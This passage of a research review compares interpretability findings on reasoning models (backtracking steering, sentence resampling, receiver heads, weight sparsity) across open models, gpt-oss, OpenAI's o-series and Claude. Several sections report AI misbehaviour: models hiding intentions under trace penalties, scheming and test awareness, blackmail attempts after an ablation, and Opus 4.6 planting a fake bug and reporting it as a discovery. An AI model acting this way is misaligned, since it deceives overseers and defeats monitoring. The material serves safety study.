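| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

In this case of distillation, a very restricted change produced most of the benefit, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that distillation has to add a great deal to the model. The result also shows why update sparsity is a poor guide to how complicated a change is, because adding $b\,a^{\top}$ slightly alters nearly every weight in the matrix.

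This test is less strict than the one with steering vectors because the adapter has up to 10 million trainable parameters, while 15 steering vectors in a model of this size have fewer than 100,000, and because the adapter responds to the input on its own. The comparison with full SFT is also limited to 1,000 traces, whereas DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples in R1's second SFT stage. Ward, Riechers and Shai say that models trained on larger datasets probably learn circuits that theirs didn't.

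The adapter's most influential layers were 44 to 46 and 62. Layers 44 to 46 are almost exactly where Cheng and colleagues' confidence direction worked best in the 32B Qwen distill and in Qwen3 32B, though nobody has tested whether the two are related. One of the adapter's directions responded to the word "Wait". Steering with the directions had an effect only at more than 50 times the normal activation, and the model then wrote "Wait" very often. Random noise also makes the Llama distill write "Wait", so the model could be reacting to disruption, and Ward, Riechers and Shai call the result inconclusive.

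### What not to assume for models trained by reward alone

The backtracking direction is the finding that needs the most care, because every reasoning model in which researchers have steered backtracking or reflection probably imitated reasoning traces at some point. The R1 distills, OLMo 3 Think and the Qwen3 models all did, and the "cold-start checkpoint" suggests that QwQ did too. There seems to be no published backtracking vector for Open-Reasoner-Zero or DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the two models in this comparison that learned from reward without imitation. Cheng and colleagues' replications show that the direction isn't confined to models trained on R1's traces, but they don't show whether it appears without any SFT on reasoning.

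The steering experiment gives a reason to doubt that it would look the same. Types that concern the model's own thinking, such as "metacognitive self-prompts", were among the three most-steered for QwQ and for two of the four distills. For the Open-Reasoner-Zero models, the most-steered types were calculation, planning and stating the answer. These rankings show only where the base and reasoning models differ most, but they suggest that pure RL at this scale changes self-monitoring less than imitating R1 does.

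Ward and colleagues' finding that steering can't make the base model backtrack probably won't carry over to pure-RL models either. They tested only one pair of 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the kind of pair on which steering the base model works worst. The hybrid built on Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B did question and correct its own answer. Nobody has tested the same vector on both a pure-RL model and its base.

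Trace length may also mean different things in the two groups. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) starts from an earlier finding that the length of RL-trained models' traces predicts how long people take on the same problems. It concludes that distillation loses this match because the student copies the teacher's wordiness without learning to spend more effort on harder problems. If so, estimates of how much rechecking a distill can skip may not apply to a model that learned its trace lengths from reward. Suppressing reflection in QwQ shortened its traces with little loss in performance, which is reassuring, but QwQ isn't a pure-RL model.

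Most large open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen3 flagships and OLMo 3 Think, were trained with both SFT and RL. QwQ is the only such model in the experiment, and its low gap recovered is closer to the distills' figures. Results from distills may therefore be a better guide to these models than the label "RL-trained" suggests. A fairly small experiment could test whether the distills' low figures come from SFT itself or from the style of the traces they imitate. It would train Qwen2.5-32B by SFT on traces from Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B, which started from the same base model, and measure the gap recovered. If it stayed near 76%, the distills' low figures would come from how much R1's traces differ from the base model's writing. If it fell to around 10%, SFT itself would be the likely cause.

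## gpt-oss and OpenAI's closed o-series

OpenAI has never released the weights of an o-series model, so outsiders cannot look for a backtracking direction in o1 or o3, or count the weights that RL changed. The two gpt-oss models are the closest relatives that outsiders can study. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company taught them to reason with RL techniques similar to those it used for o3. A finding on gpt-oss would therefore be better evidence about the o-series than the same finding on Qwen or OLMo, but there are very few findings on gpt-oss so far.

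### How closely gpt-oss resembles the closed models

OpenAI pretrained both gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, mathematics and code, and then trained them to reason using a wide range of problems from the same fields. It credits its RL techniques for the models' personality, which resembles ChatGPT's. The tokenizer is an extended version of the one in GPT-4o and o4-mini. OpenAI also ran further RL on gpt-oss-120b to test how dangerous malicious users could make it. For this it used its internal o-series training software, which it says adds capabilities while preserving the way the model reasons.

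The word "similar" leaves a lot open. OpenAI doesn't disclose the number of RL steps, the rewards, or whether gpt-oss first imitated traces from o3 or another model. The last omission matters most here, because models that imitated traces behaved very differently in the base-model steering experiment from models that learned from reward alone. OpenAI did use deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. As OpenAI originally described the method, SFT on example traces comes before RL, so gpt-oss probably imitated some traces about safety. This is little evidence of where its mathematical reasoning came from.

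gpt-oss-120b performs similarly to o4-mini on several benchmarks but differs clearly on others. It resisted attempts to extract its system prompt 83% of the time, compared with 99% for o4-mini. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it answered 17% correctly, compared with 23% for o4-mini. Size probably explains the SimpleQA gap, since smaller models store fewer facts, but the gap in protecting the system prompt suggests that the later training also differed.

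OpenAI put no direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning traces of either gpt-oss model. Its earlier research had found that when training penalises bad thoughts in the trace, a model can learn to hide its intentions and still misbehave. The lack of direct pressure makes gpt-oss a good subject for sentence analysis, because no reward directly favoured sentences that sounded right. Training still shaped the traces indirectly, since rewarding correct answers also reinforces whatever reasoning the model wrote before them, and OpenAI had to teach the models how much to write at each of the three effort levels.

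gpt-oss also writes its reasoning in an "analysis" channel and its answer in a "final" channel, whereas most open reasoning models put their reasoning between a pair of tags, so scripts written for other models can fail on its traces. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b produced an analysis channel in all 1,000 test cases with reasoning effort set to "none". Because the researchers expected no reasoning at that setting, their script scored trace and answer together and marked 95 logic answers as unreadable. OpenAI trained the model only for low, medium and high effort, so anyone who wants a no-reasoning control for gpt-oss has to check that the reasoning stopped.

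The same researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b and a Qwen model with the same recipe and corpus. Removing the half of the corpus that contained no reasoning raised Qwen's score by 6.9 points and lowered gpt-oss's by 5.6. They ran each condition only once and have no explanation for the difference, but it is a reason not to assume that gpt-oss responds to training the way Qwen does.

### What the missing checkpoints rule out

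Outside researchers can't measure update sparsity in gpt-oss, because that requires the weights from before and after a training stage, and OpenAI released only the final weights. Comparing gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b doesn't help, because they are separate models with different numbers of layers, and a weight in one has no counterpart in the other.

Even if OpenAI released the weights from just before RL, the number format would make the comparison hard to interpret. Rounding to bfloat16 already hides small changes in other models, and gpt-oss uses a much coarser format, MXFP4, for its feed-forward weights, which make up about 98% of gpt-oss-120b. Each weight gets 4 bits and each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight, the figure OpenAI gives. Before scaling, a weight can take only 15 distinct values, which are zero and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5,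 2, 3, 4 and 6.

If a weight is exactly 1 on this scale, the next value up is 1.5, so the stored number changes only when the weight rises past 1.25, an increase of 25%. In bfloat16, an increase of about 0.4%, 1/64 as much, is enough. The shared scale could also make changes look larger than they are, because a new scale for a block changes the real value of every nonzero weight in it. A fair measurement would need the more precise copy of the weights that training software usually keeps.

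The base-model steering test is impossible for the same reason. Ward and colleagues needed base Llama to build their vector and to try steering with it. The gap-recovered experiment and the crosscoder also need the base model.

Outsiders could fine-tune gpt-oss to write like a base model, but this wouldn't restore the original base model, because changes RL made inside the network might remain. If the fine-tuned model backtracked under steering, the ability could have come from either pretraining or RL. The published models are therefore not enough to determine whether OpenAI's training created a backtracking mechanism or connected one that pretraining had already built.

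### Steering and sentence studies on gpt-oss

Searches of recent preprints found no study that steers backtracking in either gpt-oss model, uses a sparse autoencoder to look for a backtracking feature, resamples the models' reasoning traces sentence by sentence, or looks for receiver heads. It is therefore an open question whether the models have a backtracking direction, or whether particular sentences in their traces determine their answers.

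Two existing studies come close to this question but don't answer it. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) examines whether internal representations of thoughts are valid in gpt-oss-20b, the 32B Qwen distill and several Llama models, but not whether a direction triggers rechecking. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested both gpt-oss models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, but they studied only the text of the traces.

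Cheng and colleagues built their steering directions entirely from finished reasoning models, so the missing base checkpoint can't explain the lack of steering studies on gpt-oss. Size is also an unlikely obstacle, since gpt-oss-20b is smaller than the models they steered and runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

The mixture-of-experts architecture of gpt-oss would complicate steering. Each layer sends a token through only 4 of its sub-networks (out of 32 in the smaller model and 128 in the larger), chosen based on the residual stream. A steering vector can therefore change which sub-networks process the token. Weak steering might have no effect until it changes this selection, and the behaviour might then change abruptly. This needn't prevent steering, since reflection vectors worked in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is also a mixture-of-experts model.

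The gpt-oss models also differ from the R1 distills in their attention. In every other layer, a head can attend only to the last 128 tokens, or about four sentences of the length that Bogdan and colleagues found in the Qwen distill. Receiver heads attend to sentences from much earlier in the trace, so they could occur only in the other layers, which contain 768 of the 1,536 heads in gpt-oss-20b and 1,152 of the 2,304 in gpt-oss-120b.

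Finally, a gpt-oss head can attend to nothing. The weight it gives to an earlier token $i$ has the form

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ is the token's score and $b$ is a bias that the head learned in training. In an ordinary transformer there is no $e^b$, so the weights add up to 1. If two earlier tokens each have a score of 0 and $e^b$ is 2, each token gets a weight of 0.25 and half of the attention goes nowhere.

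This affects the search for receiver heads, because kurtosis measures how peaked a head's attention is but not its total amount. A head that gives almost no attention could rank as a strong receiver head if the little it gives goes to one sentence. Researchers would need to set a minimum for total attention before ranking the heads.

Resampling is possible but can take a lot of compute. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b writes more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem on average. If its sentences are about as long as the Qwen distill's, an average trace has nearly 700 sentences, and 100 rollouts from each would take almost 700 million tokens, compared with about 30 million per trace in the original study. Easier problems or a lower effort setting would shorten the traces considerably.

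### How often gpt-oss writes "Wait"

gpt-oss does use the word, but far less often than the models in which researchers have steered backtracking. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted it in the output of 120 models and checkpoints, mostly on MATH-500 problems. For gpt-oss-120b they sampled 800 traces at each effort level. They also looked for revisions, meaning sentences that change an earlier value, contradict an earlier statement or restart a derivation. They then computed how many of these opened with "wait", "hmm", "actually", "but" or a similar marker.

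| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Share written exactly "Wait," | Revisions that open with a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Under 0.01 | Too few cases | 7.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 0.4 | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium effort | 0.8 | 0.4% | 16.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 0.8 | 9.9% | 20.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3.3 | 87.3% | 56.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 4.4 | 89.3% | 62.6% |

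The figures in the first column aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers sampled gpt-oss at a temperature of 1.0 and the two lower models at 0.6. Temperature sets how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. One OLMo checkpoint wrote "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens at 1.0 and 76 times at 0.6. Temperature doesn't always have this effect, since the rate for its base model barely changed, but Kou and colleagues compare rates only within one series of checkpoints at fixed settings. The fivefold gap between gpt-oss and QwQ is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

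The last column is less reliable. A language model helped identify the revisions, and in a check on the OLMo base model it labeled 26.0% of sentences as revisions, while human experts labeled 1.3%. So many of the unmarked revisions in gpt-oss may not be revisions.

gpt-oss still rechecks its work, as the trace studies by Lee and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues showed. It mostly uses other words for it. A steering experiment that scored gpt-oss by counting "Wait" would start from less than one occurrence per 1,000 tokens and could miss most of any effect. A script that looks for the word with its comma would miss more than 90% of the few cases there are.

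The low rate may reflect how OpenAI trained the model. Kou and colleagues examined 18 RL runs that started from base models without the word, and in 17 of them the model still hardly used it after training, although accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points. Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B wrote it 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. But 13 of 14 models that learned from reasoning traces started using it. On this evidence, gpt-oss looks closer to a model that learned from reward than to one that imitated traces.

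Another of their experiments undermines that inference. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait,", after which the model wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of RL, the word did not appear once in about 3 million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Longer traces were more likely to hit the length limit and earn no reward, which could have favoured traces without rechecks, but the word also vanished when the researchers raised the limit. RL can therefore erase a word that a model learned by imitation. In OLMo 3, however, RL raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. A rate of 0.8 fits several training histories, and OpenAI hasn't said which is right.

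Kou and colleagues also have a test that would show what the word signals in gpt-oss. They give a model the start of a correct solution and a copy of it with one arithmetic error, let it continue from both, and record whether "wait" appears within two sentences. The measure of sensitivity is

$$d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FA})$$

where HR is the share of continuations with the word after an error, FA is the share with the word when there was no error, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A value of 0 means that the word carries no information about errors.

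For the OLMo model after RL without SFT, the word followed 73.7% of the flawed solutions and 25.4% of the correct ones. The z-scores of these rates are 0.63 and −0.66, so $d'$ is about 1.29. The base model's rates were 47.1% and 19.9%, which give a $d'$ of 0.77. After RL, the word distinguished flawed solutions from correct ones better, but it also followed correct solutions more often. Anyone with the gpt-oss weights could run this test, since it only requires starting the model partway through a solution. Because gpt-oss uses other words more often, the test should count those as well.

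### Summaries in place of traces

Users of the o-series see much less of the model's reasoning than users of gpt-oss. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said that it would hide the raw trace and show a summary written by a model. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace. The last reason is connected to its decision about gpt-oss. OpenAI wanted the trace to show what the model is really considering, so it avoided training the trace to sound acceptable, and it then didn't want to show users the unpolished text. It likewise advises developers who build on gpt-oss to filter, moderate or summarise traces before users see them, because the traces can contain invented facts and language that breaks OpenAI's policies.

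The competitive reason is distillation. The R1 distills prove that a smaller model can learn a great deal from published traces, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* describes summarising them as a common defence. The paper also notes drawbacks for honest readers, since a summary can introduce errors and obscure key steps of the logic.

Without the raw trace or the weights, an outsider can't run any of the sentence methods on o3. Resampling and forced answering need a point in the trace to continue from, which a summary doesn't provide, and attention methods need the weights. An outsider can only send the same question many times and record the answers. In the base-16 example, this would give the share of right answers when sampling from before the first sentence, but it wouldn't show the jump at sentence 13.

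Even an accurate summary may be a poor guide to which sentences in the reasoning matter. For the base-16 problem, such a summary could be one line stating that the model converted the number to decimal and counted 19 bits. That line would omit the mistaken estimate of 20, the moment of doubt and the order of events.

Word counts in a summary don't measure the reasoning model's own word use, because another model chose the words. A summary would hide the drop in "Wait" that Macar and colleagues saw after a misleading hint. No single sentence accounted for the hint's effect, so a summariser would have no sentence to pick out.

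Researchers also can't paste a summary into an open model and treat it as that model's reasoning. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into traces in their blackmail scenario and recorded whether the next 128 characters changed. Sentences from a different model had no effect 26.1% of the time, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model itself had produced at that point. A summary differs from the model's own writing at least as much as another model's sentences do, so any result would describe how the open model reacts to foreign text, not how o3 reached its answer.

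A provider can also remove the most important sentences from a reasoning trace without making it look damaged. *Hiding in Plain Sight* tested this as a defence against distillation, aiming to make traces less useful for training other models while keeping them readable. The method scores each sentence with receiver heads, then deletes high-scoring sentences, starting with expressions of doubt, plans and self-checks. The deletions happen after the model has finished, so the final answers don't change. Nothing suggests that OpenAI does this, but the method shows that a readable trace with a correct answer may be missing its most influential sentences.

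In the same paper, two unrelated models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, read the same 128 maths traces, and each scored the sentences with its own receiver heads. The two rankings correlated at 0.70 before any distillation between the models. An open model could perhaps be used to estimate which sentences a closed model attends to, if the full trace were public. But some of the agreement may arise because receiver-head scores depend on a sentence's position in the trace. The ranking would also show only how the open model reads the text.

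Full traces can also omit the reasons for an answer. Gema and colleagues gave 15 open models, including both sizes of gpt-oss, a cue about the user's preferences, such as political leaning, either in the user's message or in a tool's output. When an answer followed the cue, they checked whether the trace stated a decision to tailor the answer. Every model stated this decision less often when the cue came from a tool, even though the wording was identical. Higher reasoning effort made the gpt-oss models state the decision more often in all conditions, but didn't close the gap between user and tool cues. Resampling can only measure sentences that the model wrote, so it couldn't attribute an answer to a decision missing from the trace. A summary of such a trace would omit the decision too.

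### What OpenAI has published about its closed models

OpenAI can read the raw traces of its own models, and its o1 announcement included a handful of complete examples. These show how an early o1 wrote, but OpenAI chose them, and with only one trace per problem there is no distribution of answers to compare.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) examined o3 and o4-mini in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception. The paper includes raw excerpts from the models' reasoning traces. The researchers trained the models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, and found that the traces often mention that the model might be in a test. They report causal evidence that this awareness lowers the rate of covert behaviour.

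This comes closest to a sentence-importance result on a closed OpenAI model, since it suggests that what the model writes about its situation affects what it does. It doesn't replicate the finding of Bogdan and colleagues, because it covers only one kind of thought in deception scenarios and doesn't rank plans, doubts and calculations by their effect on an answer. It also doesn't examine activations, so it can't show whether o3 has a backtracking direction.

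The excerpts also show a practical obstacle to applying the sentence studies on open models to o3. Those studies use a language model to sort sentences into plans, doubts, calculations and so on. Kou and colleagues, citing the same study, note that o3 developed hard-to-read terms that became more frequent over RL. If o3 gives ordinary words its own meanings, the labeller could put many sentences into the wrong category, even with full access to the trace. gpt-oss may not have this problem to the same degree, so a labelling scheme that works on gpt-oss would need to be checked again on o3.

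OpenAI has studied whether someone who reads a model's reasoning trace can tell what the model is doing. This research found that penalising bad thoughts teaches a model to hide them. The finding bears indirectly on sentence analysis, because it shows that the link between text and behaviour depends on training. Two models could have the same internal mechanism but very different traces if a developer had trained one of them under such a penalty.

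*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared many models and found that longer traces are generally easier to monitor, and that RL at the scale then in use didn't materially reduce monitorability. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports lower monitorability, so that conclusion may not extend to the newest models.

Neither result is evidence about directions, heads or weights, because a monitor could predict a model's behaviour from its trace whether one backtracking direction or a hundred separate signals produced the rechecks. But if a newer model is less monitorable, meaning that its trace reveals less about its decisions, then finding "Wait", plans and rechecks in that trace is weaker evidence that the model reasons the way gpt-oss does.

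## Claude: visible reasoning and the developer's own internal studies

OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from the start, whereas Anthropic showed the reasoning of one early model in full and then stopped. Anthropic has also published more than OpenAI about how its recent models work internally, but outsiders can check very little of that work.

### What users can read

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with an extended thinking mode, in February 2025, and described it at launch as outputting its thinking before its response. Claude 4 followed in May 2025. For Claude on Amazon's cloud service, AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* lists full thinking output for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and summaries for the Claude 4 models. Customers who want the full thinking of a Claude 4 model have to ask their account team, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*.

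Anthropic's *Thinking* describes the rules as of autumn 2026. No setting returns any model's raw reasoning, and a different model writes the summaries. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return a summary by default, with more detail in its first few lines. Opus 4.7 and later models return an empty field unless the user asks for a summary. The page's table of models starts with the 4.5 generation, which suggests that Anthropic no longer offers Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly. If so, outsiders can study raw Claude reasoning mainly in saved traces.

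### Continuing from an edited trace

Resampling requires a model to continue from a chosen point in its trace, and Anthropic doesn't allow this for any Claude model while thinking is on. Each thinking block carries a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When a user sends the conversation back, the server decrypts the signature and gives the model the original reasoning. If the server originally returned the block empty, it ignores any text the user adds to it. For several of the newest models, the server also checks whether the user has changed anything earlier in the conversation.

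Users of Claude models before the 4.6 generation can turn thinking off, write the opening of an ordinary reply, and have the model continue it. They could resample a step-by-step solution this way, but it would not be the same kind of text as the reasoning trace. Newer models don't support prewritten openings.

| Experiment | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 to 4.6 | Opus 4.7 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
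| Counting "Wait" or sorting sentences by type | On the raw trace | On a summary, or the raw trace by arrangement for Claude 4 | On a summary |
| Checking whether the trace mentions a hint | On the raw trace | As above | On a summary |
| Resampling or forced answering inside the trace | No | No | No |
| Resampling an ordinary reply with thinking off | Yes | Up to 4.5 | No |
| Measuring how long the reasoning was | Yes | Yes | Yes |
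| Steering, attention heads, update sparsity | No | No | No |

Researchers can measure the length of Claude's reasoning because Anthropic bills for the full reasoning, not the summary. They can subtract the tokens of the visible answer from the billed total, and could test, for example, whether Claude reasons for longer on harder problems. Opus 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default. Temperature can affect how often a model writes "wait", so even if researchers had the raw traces, they would have to use Claude's default setting when comparing it with open models.

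### Reading words from the middle of the network

Anthropic has Claude's weights, so it can run every experiment in the table. In 2025 it traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, following how internal features combine to produce an answer. That model has no extended thinking mode, so the work is useful background but doesn't cover the kind of reasoning model discussed here.

The most detailed recent study is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, which Anthropic published on 6 July 2026 alongside a summary, *A global workspace in language models*. Its main subject is Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some experiments on Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The researchers wanted to find the concepts that a model could put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does. They built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which computes for each layer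 $\ell$ the matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The matrix $J_\ell$ gives the average effect of a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ on $h_{\text{final},t'}$, over 1,000 texts similar to pretraining data. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores produces a ranked list of words.

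The logit lens, which Ward and colleagues used on their backtracking vector, skips the Jacobian lens's first multiplication. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, the later layers usually move the first entry into the second, and the score for "spider" is the second entry after the last layer. For an activation of (2, 0), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0, while the Jacobian lens first turns the activation into (0, 2) and gives it a score of 2.

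Each word has its own direction at each layer, so researchers can intervene on single concepts. Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's "spider" and "ant" components and left the rest unchanged, it answered 6. Such swaps changed the answer as intended on 54% of 50 such prompts in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

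These prompts test reasoning inside the network, before the model writes anything. To connect this to written reasoning, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write, and measured Sonnet 4.5's performance on 14 tasks. Its accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They conclude that writing steps down means the model doesn't have to hold them internally. This supports the idea that the text of a trace helps Claude reach its answers, but not the narrower claim that a few sentences account for most of that effect.

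### Signs of conflict without backtracking

Another experiment tests something closer to backtracking. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then started its reply with the option it had rejected. Right after that option, the lens gave "BUT" a high score, much higher than in the base model. Yet Sonnet 4.5 argued for the imposed option in 88% of cases and backtracked in only one case, where it said it had no preferences.

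When the imposed opening was a factual error, or a choice that clearly didn't fit the person it described, the model corrected itself or ended its turn nearly every time. Words such as "false", "despite" and "although" also scored highly in these cases, in both the base model and the finished one.

Ward and colleagues' direction in the Llama distill was likewise often active when no backtracking followed, so in both models the internal signal seems not to always lead to a change of course. But the lens readings only show that the signal is present. In the Claude study, the researchers measured how the model continued after openings that they had written and imposed, which were not part of a reasoning trace. They didn't add or remove the "BUT" direction to see whether self-correction became more or less frequent. The result is compatible with a backtracking direction in Claude but doesn't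 test for one.

The lens could also miss a backtracking direction in Claude. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of Sonnet 4.5 and become useful about 38% of the way through the model. Steering worked well about a third of the way through both the Llama distill and OLMo, and a direction at that depth in Claude would lie just below the readable range. The lens also averages over ordinary text, in which models rarely drop a line of reasoning, and detects only directions that correspond to single tokens. Failing to find a backtracking direction with the lens would therefore be weak evidence that Claude lacks one.

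### Recognising a test

The strongest causal result about Claude's written reasoning comes from a blackmail scenario similar to the one Macar and colleagues used on open models. Sonnet 4.5 usually writes in its reasoning that the situation looks like a test, and then declines to blackmail the executive. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from the middle layers at every token. Across 180 runs (30 on each of six prompts), the share in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13.

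This shows that an internal representation influences what Claude writes in its reasoning and, less often, what it does. It doesn't show that the sentence about the test affects Claude's behaviour. The researchers removed the directions while the model read the prompt as well as while it wrote, so the change in behaviour may not have depended on that sentence. To test whether it did, they could leave the activations alone, delete the sentence and let the model continue, as in resampling. Only Anthropic could run that experiment on Claude.

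Anthropic has also used the lens on transcripts from safety audits. Before releasing Opus 4.6, its auditors asked the model to find a bug in an operating system's kernel. The model failed, then decided to plant a fake bug and report it as a discovery. The lens gave "panic" at the comma where the model changed its mind and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another example, also discussed in the Opus 4.5 system card, the model ignored invented search results, and the lens gave "fake" and "injection" while it read them. Both cases are readings of individual transcripts without an intervention, and they illustrate what the lens can pick up but can't show how often Opus behaves this way.

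### Heads that pass concepts along

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for attention heads that copy the word directions from one token to later ones. They ranked the heads in the middle layers by their weights and kept the top 1%. When they switched these heads off, the model reported a concept they had planted in its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off random heads in the same layers didn't lower this rate. Receiver heads in the Qwen distill, by contrast, made a clear difference only when Bogdan and colleagues switched off hundreds of them.

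The two results are compatible because reporting a planted concept is a much narrower task than solving a maths problem. They may also involve different kinds of heads. Gurnee and colleagues chose heads that copy certain directions faithfully, wherever they attend, while a receiver head is identified by where it attends. Some heads may meet both criteria. Checking this would take one pass over a set of Claude's reasoning traces, but nobody seems to have published the result.

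### The hint test on Claude and DeepSeek-R1

In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran the same procedure on an open and a closed reasoning model, which is rare. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata, and checked whether the reasoning trace mentioned the hint when the model used it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

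Young repeated the test on 12 open models, using the same six kinds of hint and 498 questions. He counted only the cases in which the hint changed the answer. If a hint moves 40 of 100 answers to the suggested option and the trace mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25%. The table gives his results under two ways of judging the traces.

| Model | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged by keywords, then three other models |
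|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |

R1's rate was about 36 points higher in Young's study than in the original. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the hosted R1 may have changed, and that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. That difference is much larger than the 14-point gap between Claude and R1 in the original study. The original comparison still has some value because both models went through the same procedure, but comparing Claude's 25% with Young's figures doesn't show that Claude is less open about hints than QwQ. The order of the open models also depends on the judge, since Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 under one and first under the other.

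Across the 12 models, traces mentioned a hint 35.5% of the time when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer, and 79.4% of the time when it was presented as an answer obtained through unauthorised access. By a cruder keyword count, gpt-oss-120b mentioned hints in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and in none of its final answers. With default settings, recent Claude models return only the final answer, so researchers could miss nearly every mention if Claude behaves the same way.

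In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated Anthropic's own version of the test from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card and got the same results within error. METR then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B maths problems they couldn't solve without clues, along with harder clues, some of which took several steps to work out.

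In 21,272 traces where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. The low rates in the original test therefore probably reflect the simplicity of the hints, which a model can use without writing anything down, more than a general property of reasoning traces. However, METR had to use an unusual prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

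The test is harder to repeat on newer Claude models. Anthropic included a section on reasoning faithfulness with clues in the Claude 4 system card of May 2025, and METR reports that Anthropic had trouble with Opus 4 ignoring the clues. When a model ignores the clues, there are few cases to score. Outsiders who repeat the test on a later model have to judge a summary of its reasoning, so if a clue isn't mentioned, the summariser may have left it out.

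The hint test doesn't measure how important individual sentences are. In the 14B Qwen distill, Macar and colleagues found that a hint's influence built up gradually over the trace. The same could be true of Claude when it uses a hint without mentioning it, but testing this would require resuming generation from points inside its trace.

### Sparse updates

None of these studies measures how many of Claude's weights RL changed. Anthropic has the checkpoints to do so, since Gurnee and colleagues compare a finished Claude model with its base model. After both models read that a user had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol and no longer felt pain, the lens gave "dangerous" and "WARNING" in the finished model and words such as "pain" and "now" in the base model. Training after the base stage evidently changed which concepts the model represents, but it could have done so by altering many weights or few.

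The paper also follows one deliberately misaligned model through its training. Researchers fine-tuned it on invented documents about cheating on coding tasks, then trained it with RL on coding, and finally gave it safety training. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the lens after the first stage, so in this case fine-tuning on text introduced the representation before RL began. RL strengthened these words, and safety training weakened them without removing them. A weight count at each stage would make the experiment comparable with the sparsity studies.

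The evidence on Claude is therefore missing rather than negative for all three findings. These experiments include no failed attempt to steer backtracking, no ranking that found a Claude trace's sentences about equally important, and no dense update after RL. Anthropic may have run such tests internally or reported them in a system card.

### Checking the developer's results

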